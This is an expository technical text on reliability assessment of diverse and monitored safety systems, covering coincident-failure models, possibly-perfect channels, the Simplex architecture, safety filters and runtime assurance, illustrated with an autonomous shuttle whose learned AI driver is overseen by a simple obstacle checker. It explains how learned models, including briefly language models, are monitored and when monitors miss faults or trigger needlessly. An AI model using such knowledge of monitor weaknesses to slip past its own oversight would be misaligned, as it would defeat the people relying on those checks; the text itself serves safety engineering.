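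Programs can still fail together even when each one is highly reliable. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A single program fails on about 1 input in 5,000. A majority vote among five programs makes failures roughly a hundred times rarer, but if the programs failed independently, it would make them more than 100,000 times rarer. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs, rather than the five that would be enough under independence. These figures are illustrative because there were no data at the time for estimating how difficulty varies across inputs. Later experiments measured the dependence between failures directly.

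Voting can do harm. When more than half of the programs in the pool fail on a demand, a majority vote is more likely to fail on it than a single program is. If 60% of checkers missed people in dark clothing, a two-out-of-three vote among randomly chosen checkers would miss them about 65% of the time. This can happen even when the average pfd is far below one half. Eckhardt and Lee proved that majority voting helps on average if no demand makes more than half the pool fail, but someone would have to check that condition for each demand.

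The same reasoning applies to spurious activations, with harmless trips in place of hazards. Suppose that 1% of trips pass a steaming drain, where each checker raises a false alarm 40% of the time, and that the rate on all other trips is 0.1%. Each checker's average false alarm rate is still about 1 in 200. If both checkers must agree before the shuttle stops, it stops needlessly on about 1,600 trips per million, compared with 25 under independence. If either checker can stop the shuttle, the shared difficulty reduces needless stops from about 9,970 per million to 8,400, because the two false alarms often occur on the same trip.

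### Layers with different weaknesses

A designer can make the teams work differently as well as separately, for example by giving them different programming languages or test methods. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to this forced diversity in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Each method of development has its own pool of programs, and so its own difficulty function. For one program from method A and one from method B, the result is

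probability that both fail = pfd(A) × pfd(B) + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov(θA, θB), is positive if demands that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When both methods have the same difficulty function, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two layers can in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

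Suppose the shuttle has one laser checker and one camera checker. For each, 10% of hazards are hard, and it misses 41% of those and 1% of the rest. The laser checker has trouble with dark clothing, and the camera checker with people standing against a low sun. If no hazard is hard for both, they both miss 2 × 0.1 × 0.41 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.01² = 0.09% of hazards, about a third of the rate if their misses were independent. But someone in dark clothing against a low sun is hard for both, so the actual rate depends on how common such cases are.

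| Hazards that are hard for both checkers | Covariance | Both checkers miss | Missed hazards per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.0016 | 0.09% | 0.09 |
| 1% of all hazards | 0 | 0.25% | 0.25 |
| 5% of all hazards | 0.0064 | 0.89% | 0.89 |
| 10% of all hazards (complete overlap) | 0.0144 | 1.69% | 1.69 |

The checkers fail independently only when the overlap is 1% of hazards, which is what would happen if dark clothing and low sun occurred independently. Even with complete overlap, they miss no more hazards than two checkers of the same kind would, so in this model using a second design doesn't increase missed hazards if it is as good as the first.

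The formula is of little use for predicting the pfd of an actual pair. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that estimating the difficulty of even one demand would require running many separately developed programs on it, and a project usually has two or three. The results are also averages over the pool, so an actual pair may differ from them. Eckhardt and Lee note that two particular programs may fail on entirely different demands even when the pool as a whole gives no reason to expect this. In another pair from the same pool, both programs may contain the pair's worst fault.

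An assessor who wants the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for a particular pair therefore has to test that pair. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a pfd no worse than 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 representative demands without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. The numbers are the same for a diverse pair as for a single program, so diversity may reduce the pfd without making it easier to demonstrate. The shuttle would need 46 million trips to encounter 4,600 demands in normal operation.

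### A channel simple enough to be perfect

In the early 1990s, Bev Littlewood helped assess the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The plant has two safety layers, each able to shut down the reactor. The Primary Protection System runs about 100,000 lines of software, partly because it tests its own hardware and manages its redundant parts to stay available. This makes it too complex for anyone to claim that it has no faults. It was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000, but the UK Nuclear Installations Inspectorate accepted 1 in 1,000 after an analysis found that the risk would still be tolerable. The Secondary Protection System is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software. It is simple enough that an engineer might reasonably argue that its design has no faults.

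Neither of the formulas above has a place for that argument, because they treat both layers as fallible to some measurable degree. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found one that does. They call each layer a channel. Channel A is complex, and testing gives its pfd. Channel B is "possibly perfect", which means that it may be free of any fault that would ever cause a critical failure, however long it ran. If either channel can bring the system to a safe state, then

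system pfd ≤ pfd(A) × probability that B is imperfect.

The proof divides each demand into four cases, according to whether A succeeds or fails and whether B is perfect or imperfect. The system is safe in the two cases where A succeeds, and also when A fails and B is perfect, because B then acts. For the remaining case, where A fails and B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby make the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The system pfd is therefore at most the probability that A fails on this demand and B is imperfect.

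The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because B's imperfection is a property of the whole channel, fixed before the demand arrives. An assessor who already knew both probabilities would learn nothing more about how likely A is to fail on the next demand by finding a fault in B, or about how likely B is to contain a fault by seeing A fail. The two events are therefore conditionally independent, given the two probabilities.

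Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain a version of this argument with two urns. One urn contains every possible demand, with black balls for those on which A fails. The other contains every program that B's development process might have produced, with black balls for the flawed ones. Drawing a black ball from the first urn has no influence on what is drawn from the second.

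The argument would not work if the second event were "B fails on this demand", because that event depends on how hard the demand is, and the calculation would again need the unknown covariance. The worst-case assumption about an imperfect B avoids this problem because it removes the need to know how far B's failures overlap with A's. The assumption can be very pessimistic, since it treats a channel with one obscure fault as no help at all.

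A mathematical proof that B's code meets its specification is also a fact about the whole program, but it would not serve the purpose. The specification may be wrong, so the proof is evidence that B is perfect but does not guarantee that B will act on the demand.

Suppose that the shuttle has a complex checker that misses 5% of hazards and a simple one with a 1% probability of being imperfect. The bound is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%, or 0.05 missed hazards per million trips. This is an average over two outcomes. There is a 99% probability that the simple checker has no fault and the pair misses nothing, and a 1% probability that it has a fault and the pair misses up to 5 hazards per million trips. Every shuttle in the fleet would share that fault, so running more shuttles does not spread the risk.

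### Doubts about the two numbers

In reality the assessor has only beliefs about the two probabilities, and those beliefs may be correlated. If A fails in testing, for example, the assessor may wonder whether the developers of both channels misunderstood what the system should do, and so become less confident in B as well.

This affects the arithmetic in the same way that hard demands did. The assessor might think it equally likely that the project was run well or badly. If it was run well, A has a pfd of 1% and B is imperfect with probability 0.1%. If it was run badly, the figures are 9% and 1.9%. The averages are 5% and 1%, as in the previous example, but the average of the product is 0.086%, which is higher than the 0.05% obtained by multiplying the averages.

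Littlewood and Rushby argue that the only sound reason for such correlation is a fault at a level above both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a shared mechanism. They put all doubts of this kind into one number, C, the probability that a shared fault makes A certain to fail and B certain to be imperfect. The assessor's probability of system failure is then at most

C + (1 − C) × P(A) × P(B),

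where P(A) and P(B) are the assessor's average estimates for the two channels if there is no shared fault. As plausible figures for a well-built system, they suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for A and 10⁻² for B, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of that total comes from C. If the engineers improved both channels until each figure was 10⁻⁴, the product would shrink to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵.

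The value of C is a judgement. In British nuclear practice, the recommended minimum claim for common-cause faults is 10⁻⁵, and Littlewood and Rushby borrow that limit so that C is large enough to absorb the correlation. The value of A can come from testing. For B, they think values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible after thorough analysis and formal verification, but they concede that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. B is probably the weakest part of the method because it is hard to check against experience. While a single test failure would disprove perfection, testing cannot confirm that the probability of imperfection was 1% and not 10%.

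Littlewood and Povyakalo later found a rule that doesn't require the assessor to judge the correlation. Littlewood and Rushby quote it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that B's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴. The doubts are 5% and 10%, so the probability that at least one claim is wrong is at most 15%, however the doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the system pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

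This gives only a confidence level, and the average pfd can be far worse. Zhao and colleagues consider an assessor who is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident in a figure of 10⁻² for B. If nothing limits how bad the two values could be in the remaining 5% of cases, both channels might be useless together, and the bound on the average pfd is about 5%. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is no worse than 10⁻³ and B's figure is no worse than 10⁻¹, the bound drops to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Almost all the improvement comes from ruling out extreme values, and the assessor needs a reason to rule them out.

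Testing also provides surprisingly little support for perfection. A long run without failures may mean that B is perfect, or only that its pfd is very small, and no number of successful tests separates the two for certain. Under the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with an assessor's limited beliefs, confidence in perfection might not rise even after infinitely many successes. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd no greater than some tiny number ε. For a reactor that makes two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of about 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its whole life. The bound becomes

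system pfd ≤ ε × (1 − q) + pfd(A) × q,

where q is the probability that B is not quasi-perfect. With ε = 0 this is Littlewood and Rushby's result again. A shuttle fleet that makes 10 million trips in its life would meet about 1,000 demands, so an ε of 10⁻⁵ would be suitable. If q is 1%, the shuttle's bound rises only from 0.050% to 0.051%.

Successful tests raise confidence in quasi-perfection only slowly. In an illustration by Zhao and colleagues with ε = 10⁻⁶, the starting assumptions include at least a 90% probability that B is perfect. The bound on q starts at about 10% and falls to 4.7% after 1,000 successful demands and 2.5% after 100,000. It becomes negligible only after 10 million. If the starting probability of perfection is 22%, the bound is still 74% after 100,000 successes. Most of the confidence therefore has to come from B's simplicity and from analysis of its design.

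### Needless trips and monitored aircraft systems

So far the bound covers only missed demands. When either channel can shut the system down, either can also do so needlessly, and Littlewood and Rushby extend the analysis to these failures of commission. Let d be the rate of demands. Let F(A) be the rate at which A trips the system needlessly, and F(B) the same rate for B if B is imperfect in this respect. Let Q(B) be the probability that it is. With costs c₁ for a missed demand and c₂ and c₃ for needless trips by A and B,

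risk per hour ≤ c₁ × d × (C + P(A) × P(B)) + c₂ × F(A) + c₃ × F(B) × Q(B).

A low demand rate reduces only the term for missed demands, because a channel can trip needlessly at any time. This is another form of the base-rate effect in the shuttle calculations. Any system with A already has the risk of needless trips by A, and adding B introduces the last term.

A checker can be perfect against missed demands without being perfect against needless stops. For example, one that stopped the shuttle on every trip would never miss a demand but would be useless. The assessor therefore has to argue for P(B) and Q(B) separately. If there is a 1% probability that B is prone to needless stops, and a B with that fault would needlessly stop 1 trip in 200, the expected rate is 50 needless stops per million trips.

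For aircraft, which cannot simply shut down, Littlewood and Rushby analyse what they call a monitored architecture. Like the shuttle's AI driver and obstacle checker, it pairs an operational channel with a simple monitor, and something else takes over when the monitor raises an alarm. The operational channel A has a failure rate F(A) instead of a pfd, and only the monitor B can cause a spurious activation. With F(B), P(B) and Q(B) now describing the monitor, the two bounds are

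- rate of undetected failures ≤ M₁ + F(A) × P(B)
- rate of spurious activations ≤ M₂ + F(B) × Q(B)

M₁ and M₂ are the rates due to anything that the operational channel and its monitor share, such as a sensor.

If M₁ is small, a monitor with a 1 in 1,000 probability of being imperfect reduces undetected failures almost a thousandfold. For the shuttle, that would mean 0.1 missed hazards per million trips plus whatever M₁ contributes. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that stronger evidence might be needed if spurious activations are dangerous, with Q(B) as low as 1 in a million. Representative testing could relax this to around 1 in 1,000 by showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely activate spuriously. Aircraft guidelines already allow a moderately assured operational channel with a highly assured monitor to count as a highly assured system, and Littlewood and Rushby offer their formulas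 as a possible basis for such rules.

A monitored system can fail even when the monitor's own code has no fault. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier was in control, but it could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the warning computer discarded that warning unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had better data. If so, a measure against spurious activations caused a missed demand. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

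In May 1997, while the crew of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls, a monitor triggered an automatic reset that temporarily blanked their instrument displays. It had detected roll rates above 40 degrees per second, which its designers considered implausible and treated as a sign of a fault in the data bus that carries signals between the aircraft's computers. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor, working as specified, triggered a spurious reset when one was most dangerous.

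Littlewood and Rushby conclude that even a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it monitors. They argue that a monitor in the A340 should have checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have given an earlier warning with little risk of false alarms. For Flight 903, they doubt that a good enough property was available and suggest that the designers should have changed the architecture instead.

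An assessor cannot simply include the quality of the property in the probability of perfection, because that quality varies from one demand to another. For example, "roll rate above 40 degrees per second" indicates a faulty bus well in normal flight but poorly in a stall. Quality is therefore a matter of reliability, not perfection. The specification makes some demands more difficult than others, and the product rule does not account for this variation.

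### Learned monitors and simple checkers

Littlewood and Rushby wrote about conventional software, but under their conditions channel A can also be a learned model, provided that the tests represent the conditions in service. Their proof requires only a probability of failure on demand (pfd) or a failure rate for channel A, regardless of how it works inside. If the model is retrained, it needs a new estimate.

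A learned monitor can hardly serve as channel B, because one failure in testing refutes a claim of perfection, and a monitor that misses 5% of hazards fails within a few dozen tests. The probability of imperfection is then 1, and the bound on the system pfd is just the pfd of A, as if the monitor were not there. Quasi-perfection does not help, since 5% is far above any useful ε. The monitor may still prevent many accidents, but the credit for it has to come from measuring how often the two models fail together, because the covariance between their failures is unknown and similar training data may well make it positive.

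The shuttle's obstacle checker is a better candidate, because engineers can state its rule formally and prove that the code follows it. They can also use runtime verification, in which a tool generates a monitor directly from the formal rule. Some limits on language models are equally simple, such as a rule that a shopping assistant may not spend more than £100 without approval. A monitor for "give no dangerous advice" will probably have to be learned, because that rule is not so simple.

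Even for the obstacle checker, the claim covers only the specified property. Suppose that among every 100 hazards the AI driver mishandles, 95 involve a solid object that appears in the laser data. The laser does not register the other five, such as people in dark clothing. If the checker has a 0.1% probability of being imperfect, it misses up to 5.1 hazards in 100 on average, which is no improvement on the checker with a pfd of 5% that the shuttle started with. A better proof could reduce only the 0.1, because the other five hazards are outside the specified property.

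The checker's pfd also changes as the AI driver changes. If further training halves the driver's errors with visible solid objects and leaves its other errors unchanged, it mishandles 52.5 hazards per million trips instead of 100. The checker still misses about five of them, so its pfd rises from about 5% to almost 10%, even though its code is unchanged.

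## Design analyses of when the fallback takes over and when it hands back

The obstacle checker on a moving shuttle has to act at the right time. A correct alarm that comes 2 metres too late is a missed demand, and one that comes 10 metres early may cause a needless stop. The designer therefore needs one rule for when the fallback takes over from the AI driver and another for when the AI driver gets control back.

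### The Simplex architecture

Engineers first used the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to try out complex new controllers on systems where a failure would be dangerous. Lui Sha explained the reasoning behind it in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), where he questioned the common belief that diverse software is necessarily robust. Simplex pairs a complex program with a simple one instead of another complex one. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes the result as a system that keeps the safety of the simple program and gains the features of the complex one.

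The architecture has an advanced controller (the primary), a verified baseline controller (the fallback) and a decision module (the monitor). Engineers work out in advance the baseline's recoverable set, which contains the states from which the baseline can still bring the system to safety. The system then repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the system would reach by following that command for one time step.
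3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the system carries out the command.
4. If it is not, the baseline controller takes over.
5. Once the system is well inside the set again, the decision module may hand control back.

The safety argument is that the system starts in the recoverable set and each command it carries out keeps it there, so the baseline can always recover it. This depends on the baseline, the decision module, the sensor readings and the prediction being correct, but not on the advanced controller, which may be a learned model.

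In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008), Sha uses sorting as an example. Engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a faster, more complicated one. They allow the fast program to reorder the items in a list but not to change them, and a small verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list as the fallback. Because the check is exact, the fallback never replaces a correct result that arrived on time.

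No exact check exists for a steering command, so the decision module tests a weaker property, whether the baseline could still recover afterwards. As Sha describes the rule, the module rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts the rest. A poor command can pass this test, which is harmless as long as recovery remains possible. But the module also rejects a good command if it leads outside the set of states from which the baseline can recover, so even a perfectly built switch can produce spurious activations.

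A fallback can also restrict the primary without taking over. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle, even if the normal controller could fly safely outside that range.

The layers must also fail independently. Sha requires that faults in the complex software neither corrupt nor delay the simple component. According to *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022), such designs assume that no failure affects all the components, an assumption that may not hold under a malicious attack.

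### How caution makes the shuttle stop more often

For the shuttle, the recoverable set follows from its stopping distance. If the shuttle travels at speed v, the brakes act after a delay t and they slow it at a rate a, then

stopping distance = vt + v²/2a.

A state is recoverable if the clear distance ahead is longer than the shuttle's stopping distance. At 8 metres per second (29 km/h), with a delay of half a second and braking of 4 m/s² on a dry road, the shuttle travels 4 metres during the delay and 8 metres while braking, so the checker must take over when an obstacle is 12 metres ahead. If the AI driver could speed up between two scans, the checker would have to allow for that too.

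The designer does not know any of these figures exactly. The computer may be slow, wet leaves may weaken the braking, and the laser's distance reading may be off. A cautious designer allows for each, which makes the checker take over earlier.

To see how often this causes a needless stop, suppose that on every trip the shuttle comes up behind one parked van, and the AI driver steers safely round it at full speed. The distance from the van at which it starts to steer follows a bell curve with a mean of 27.5 metres and a standard deviation of 6 metres. If it starts closer to the van than the checker's switching distance, the checker stops the shuttle needlessly. Each row of the table keeps the allowances from the rows above it.

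| Allowance | Switching distance | Trips with a needless stop |
|---|---|---|
| None (dry road, exact measurements) | 12.0 m | 0.5% |
| Delay of 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5 | 14.4 m | 1.5% |
| Braking of 2.5 m/s² instead of 4 | 19.2 m | 8.3% |
| Laser error of 1 metre | 20.2 m | 11% |

The switching distance grows by about 70%, but needless stops increase more than twentyfold because the threshold moves into the range where the AI driver normally operates. With 20 minutes lost per stop, the total time lost rises from 0.5% to 11% of trip time.

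The shuttle needs the extra 8 metres on wet leaves, where switching at 12 metres would leave it moving at about 5 metres per second when it reached the obstacle. It doesn't need them on a dry day, so a fixed rule set for the worst day reduces availability on every other day.

### Enlarging the recoverable set

The designer can reduce needless takeovers by estimating the recoverable set more accurately. A common method uses a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls while the baseline is in control. If it falls from every state where its value is below 1, all those states are recoverable. The method usually leaves out some recoverable states, and entering any of them can trigger a needless takeover.

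*The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2026) applies Simplex to a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm, with a small neural network as the primary controller and a conventional linear controller as the fallback. The researchers combined the two angles and two speeds into an instability index, which is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. They chose the index so that the estimated set was the largest ellipsoid their method could fit inside the true recoverable set.

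Counting an unrecoverable state as recoverable would be much more dangerous than leaving out a recoverable one. The researchers checked for the more dangerous error by sampling the edge of the set in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%, and found none. They concluded that the ellipsoid was a coarse underestimate of the true set. Partly for that reason, and partly to save computing time, they skipped the prediction in step 2 and tested only the current state. This never caused a failure in their experiments, but without the prediction the step-by-step safety argument no longer strictly holds, and the pendulum's safety depends instead on the margin between the ellipsoid and the true set.

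Better estimation methods can recover some of that margin. The method in *Robust Region-of-Attraction Estimation* (Topcu, Packard and colleagues, 2010) finds states that are recoverable for every parameter value within given limits, then refines the estimate to make it less conservative. The computation required grows quickly with the number of variables. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) reports that many methods for designing safe controllers suffer from an explosion in the number of states and large approximation errors when a system has many dimensions.

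A stronger fallback can also recover from more states. Harder braking would shorten the shuttle's stopping distance but might throw standing passengers to the floor. A fallback that could steer as well as brake would recover from more states, but it would need to perceive the road and would be much harder to verify.

The designer could also have the system measure the road surface and use the longer switching distance only when the road is slippery. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues examine a related proposal for cars in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023). A learned model estimates a quantity such as the grip between tyres and road, and the system substitutes a worst-case value whenever the estimate is too uncertain. In an adaptive version, the system accepts more uncertainty when the situation seems less risky.

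Fenn and colleagues doubt that this would be acceptable in aviation, especially for critical functions. Learned models can assign high confidence to wrong outputs, and judging how risky a situation is may depend on the same perception that is in doubt. Reducing the margin also conflicts with an aviation design principle of reserving margins for unforeseen conditions. The first two objections also apply to a shuttle. To avoid needless stops on dry days, its operator would have to show that the system almost never mistakes a wet road for a dry one.

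### Correcting the primary instead of replacing it

A safety filter changes the primary's command as little as necessary to keep the system in a safe set. Many filters use a control barrier function, a measure h of the remaining margin that must stay at or above zero. For the shuttle, h can be the clear distance d minus the stopping distance:

h = d − vt − v²/2a.

The filter does not let h shrink faster than in proportion to what is left of it, so dh/dt ≥ −kh for some constant k. If the obstacle is stationary and u is the shuttle's acceleration, this becomes

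u ≤ (kh − v) / (t + v/a).

With a delay of 0.8 seconds and braking of 2.5 m/s², the limit at 8 metres per second is u ≤ (kh − 8)/4. If k is 1 per second, the filter starts to brake gently when h falls below 8 metres, at 27.2 metres from the obstacle. A Simplex switch with the same assumptions would not act until 19.2 metres from the obstacle, and would then brake fully.

The filter acts much more often than the switch. In the parked-van example, it would slow the shuttle at least slightly on about 48% of trips, compared with 8.3% for the switch. Most of these corrections last about a second and need no attendant, so they take up far less time than full stops. A smaller k makes the braking gentler but starts it sooner. With k at 0.5 per second, the filter would slow the shuttle on about 90% of trips. Such frequent corrections make it harder for an attendant to notice when the AI driver is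 failing.

The filter needs an accurate value of d. According to *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023), existing safety filters assume that the system's state is known perfectly, or at least to a known accuracy. That assumption fails if a learned vision model is estimating the state in unfamiliar weather.

A graded response slows the vehicle before stopping it. At 5 metres per second, the switching distance is only 10 metres even under the most cautious assumptions in the table. If the AI driver still steers round the van at the same point, needless stops therefore fall from 11% of trips to 0.2%. Slowing down for the last 50 metres before the van adds about 4 seconds to a trip. Including the remaining stops, the average delay is about 6 seconds per trip, compared with 134 seconds at full speed.

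Nesti and colleagues tested this kind of response on a small wheeled rover in a corridor. As the rover approached an obstacle, the fallback limited its speed first to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stopped it until an operator released it. The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it towards a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the stop command followed within a tenth of a second. In a simulated cyberattack, they doubled the neural network's speed commands. The speed limits slowed the rover in the bends and on part of the straight, and it finished the course without a safety stop.

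The corridor was only about 2 metres wide, so the researchers kept the zones at the rover's sides small to avoid many needless stops. They recorded no missed or needless stops, but they do not report how much of the time the learned controller stayed in charge. The network's normal top speed was 1 metre per second, so the speed limits could never slow it in ordinary runs. The experiments therefore show that the fallback works in the situations tested, but not how much it reduces availability. The network and the monitor also used the same laser data, so a laser fault could cause errors in both.

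Graded responses can also involve a person. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes a delivery van that stops when an obstacle enters a zone around it. If the obstacle is only a narrowing of the road, a remote safety driver can select a mode with a lower speed and a smaller zone that lets the van drive through. The van cannot select this mode itself, because the researchers want a person to oversee any weakening of the safety criteria.

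### Waiting before acting and before handing back

A checker can ignore brief errors by requiring several alarms in a row. If random specks trigger the shuttle's checker on 1 scan in 1,000, and successive scans are independent, three alarms in a row occur about once in a billion scans. Steam from a drain lasts much longer than three scans, so the rule doesn't filter out the false alarms it causes.

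At ten scans a second, waiting for two more scans takes 0.2 seconds, during which the shuttle travels 1.6 metres at full speed. For a parked van, the checker can start counting 1.6 metres earlier and still take over at the same point. It can't do this for a child who suddenly runs into the road. On a dry road, the shuttle would need 13.6 metres to stop instead of 12, so it would hit a child who appeared 13 metres ahead.

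A checker can also look for agreement among the points within a scan. Aniculaesei and colleagues grouped laser points into clusters and discarded isolated points that would have triggered unnecessary emergency stops. Their full-size test vehicle then drove several laps of a track without an unnecessary stop. At about 5 to 20 km/h, it stopped at least 1 metre before a stationary obstacle. The evaluation was qualitative and included no moving obstacles, for which a slower or less sensitive checker matters most.

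Handing control back to the primary also needs a rule. If the same threshold governed both takeover and return, the fallback could brake slightly, hand back control and take over again several times a second. Such rapid switching can itself make a system unstable, so designers often prevent it with hysteresis, a stricter threshold for the return than for the takeover.

In the pendulum experiment, the fallback took over when the instability index reached 1 and handed back control only when the index fell below 0.1. Because the index grows with the square of the distance from balance, the pendulum had to return to within about a third of the distance at which the fallback took over. When a push disturbed the pendulum, the neural network drove it towards instability, the fallback brought it back, and the network resumed control. Nesti and colleagues chose 0.1 by trial. A lower value would reduce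 switching further but keep the network out of service for longer.

This rule depends only on the state of the pendulum and does not test whether the network has recovered. That is reasonable after a push, which lasts only a moment, but some faults persist. In a scenario that Aniculaesei and colleagues tested on a model car, leaves block the front camera. The vehicle has stopped safely, but it would be wrong to hand control back until someone has removed the leaves. Their design lets only a human release an emergency stop.

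Requiring a person to release the shuttle after each stop wastes a lot of operating time when needless stops are common. With the most cautious assumptions in the table, the shuttle loses 11% of its trip time because each stop lasts 20 minutes. If it restarted automatically after 30 seconds with a clear path, it would lose only about 0.3%. The operator could allow an automatic restart after a first stop and require the attendant to release the shuttle if a second stop follows soon afterwards. However, the first restart could put a faulty AI driver back in control.

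### Matching the monitor to the fallback

A fallback that works in one place may be dangerous in another, for example when a shuttle stops on a level crossing. Sinha and colleagues address this with model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. At every step, their controller makes a normal plan using a learned vision model and a fallback plan using only measurements that stay reliable if the vision fails.

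Both plans begin with the same action, so the system can still follow either one after taking it. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, where the system can remain safe without the vision model. For a drone, this might be the ground in an open field. If the monitor raises an alarm, the drone follows the fallback plan it has already prepared.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip where it must not land, such as a busy road. It slowed down and crossed only once it had found a fallback plan that reached the far side. Under another controller, which looked for a fallback only after the drone's vision had failed, the drone came down in the forbidden strip. By the same principle, the shuttle would wait before the level crossing until the fallback could clear it without the AI driver. This would delay the shuttle even on trips without an alarm.

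The drone simulations assumed a perfect monitor. For a more realistic test, the researchers simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position and heading from camera images, and the fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers had trained the network on 40,000 images of clear mornings. In 20 demonstration runs without the fallback, rain made the network's estimates so poor that the aircraft left the runway every time.

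The researchers first set the error that the normal controller should tolerate at 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres in position. A larger tolerance would require the aircraft to move more cautiously in normal operation, while a smaller one would make the monitor trigger the fallback more often. The monitor's threshold therefore depends on what the controller and fallback can handle, as well as on how unusual an image looks.

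The monitor used a second network that reconstructs camera images, and reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly. To set its threshold, the researchers recorded 100 runs in which they knew the true error, and noted the monitor's score when the error first exceeded the tolerance. If the runs include n such faults, the method limits the probability of missing a fault to a chosen level plus 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 5% needs at least 20 recorded faults. As with the language-model monitors of Schirmer and colleagues, the guarantee weakens if conditions in service differ from those in the calibration runs.

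In 900 test runs, the rate of missed faults stayed within the limit at every setting. The monitor almost never raised an alarm without a fault, even with a limit as low as 5%. With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of the runs in which the fallback acted would otherwise have ended in failure. Up to a fifth of the interventions were therefore unnecessary for safety, but nearly all of them followed a perception fault, so counting only alarms without a fault would miss most of them.

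The method does not allow a return to normal operation after an alarm. Its guarantee covers the first fault in a run, and Sinha and colleagues leave the statistics of switching back for later work. A short rain shower could therefore end the automated part of a journey. The near-zero false-alarm rate does not include this lost automated operation.

### Functions that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight cannot use braking as its fallback. Fenn and colleagues compare how well several established aviation architectures would suit a primary system that contains a learned model. In one, a monitor checks the primary system's output and disconnects the system if the output appears invalid. This is acceptable only if the aircraft can do without the function that system performs. Another architecture has a backup but no separate monitor, so the primary system has to detect its own failure and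 switch to the backup. Fenn and colleagues see limited evidence that learned systems can do this reliably.

Combining a monitor with a backup addresses both weaknesses. Engineers of automated road vehicles call this arrangement doer/checker/fallback. The corresponding pattern in aviation is runtime assurance, for which ASTM International has published a standard practice, F3269. The table compares these arrangements with voting among diverse channels.

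| Architecture | Service after an alarm | Main difficulty with a learned primary |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor only | Lost | The function must be one that the system can do without |
| Backup only | Continues on the backup | The primary must recognise its own errors |
| Monitor and backup (doer/checker/fallback) | Continues on the backup, perhaps with reduced ability | The monitor must detect every dangerous error |
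| Voting among diverse channels | Continues at full ability if most channels agree | Every channel must be capable, and their errors must differ |

Aviation rules assign components to assurance levels from A, the strictest, to E. In current practice, a conventional primary can be at level C if its monitor and backup are at level A. Fenn and colleagues see compelling evidence that runtime assurance works well in aviation, but they question whether a learned primary would meet the conditions. The primary would still need level C assurance, the monitor would have to detect all of the primary's failure conditions in all operating conditions, and those failures must not be able to disable the monitor. Separating the components may meet the last condition. Fenn and colleagues find it unclear whether anyone can meet the other two.

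Designers also disagree about whether the monitor should have its own sensor. A separate sensor can, for example, detect when visibility is too poor for the primary. Critics argue that the monitor should use the primary's inputs instead, because the primary will surely have better perception. Sharing inputs could reduce disagreements between the two layers caused by a poorer sensor, but it would also expose both to the same sensor faults.

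Fenn and colleagues stress that the designer must consider how often the backup will be in control. Suppose that a backup flight controller causes one accident per 100,000 hours of use. If it flies the aircraft 1% of the time, it contributes one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a more sensitive monitor raises that share to 10%, it contributes one per million. In a system that cannot stop, spurious activations therefore add to the accident rate, and the designer must weigh these added accidents against those the more sensitive monitor prevents.

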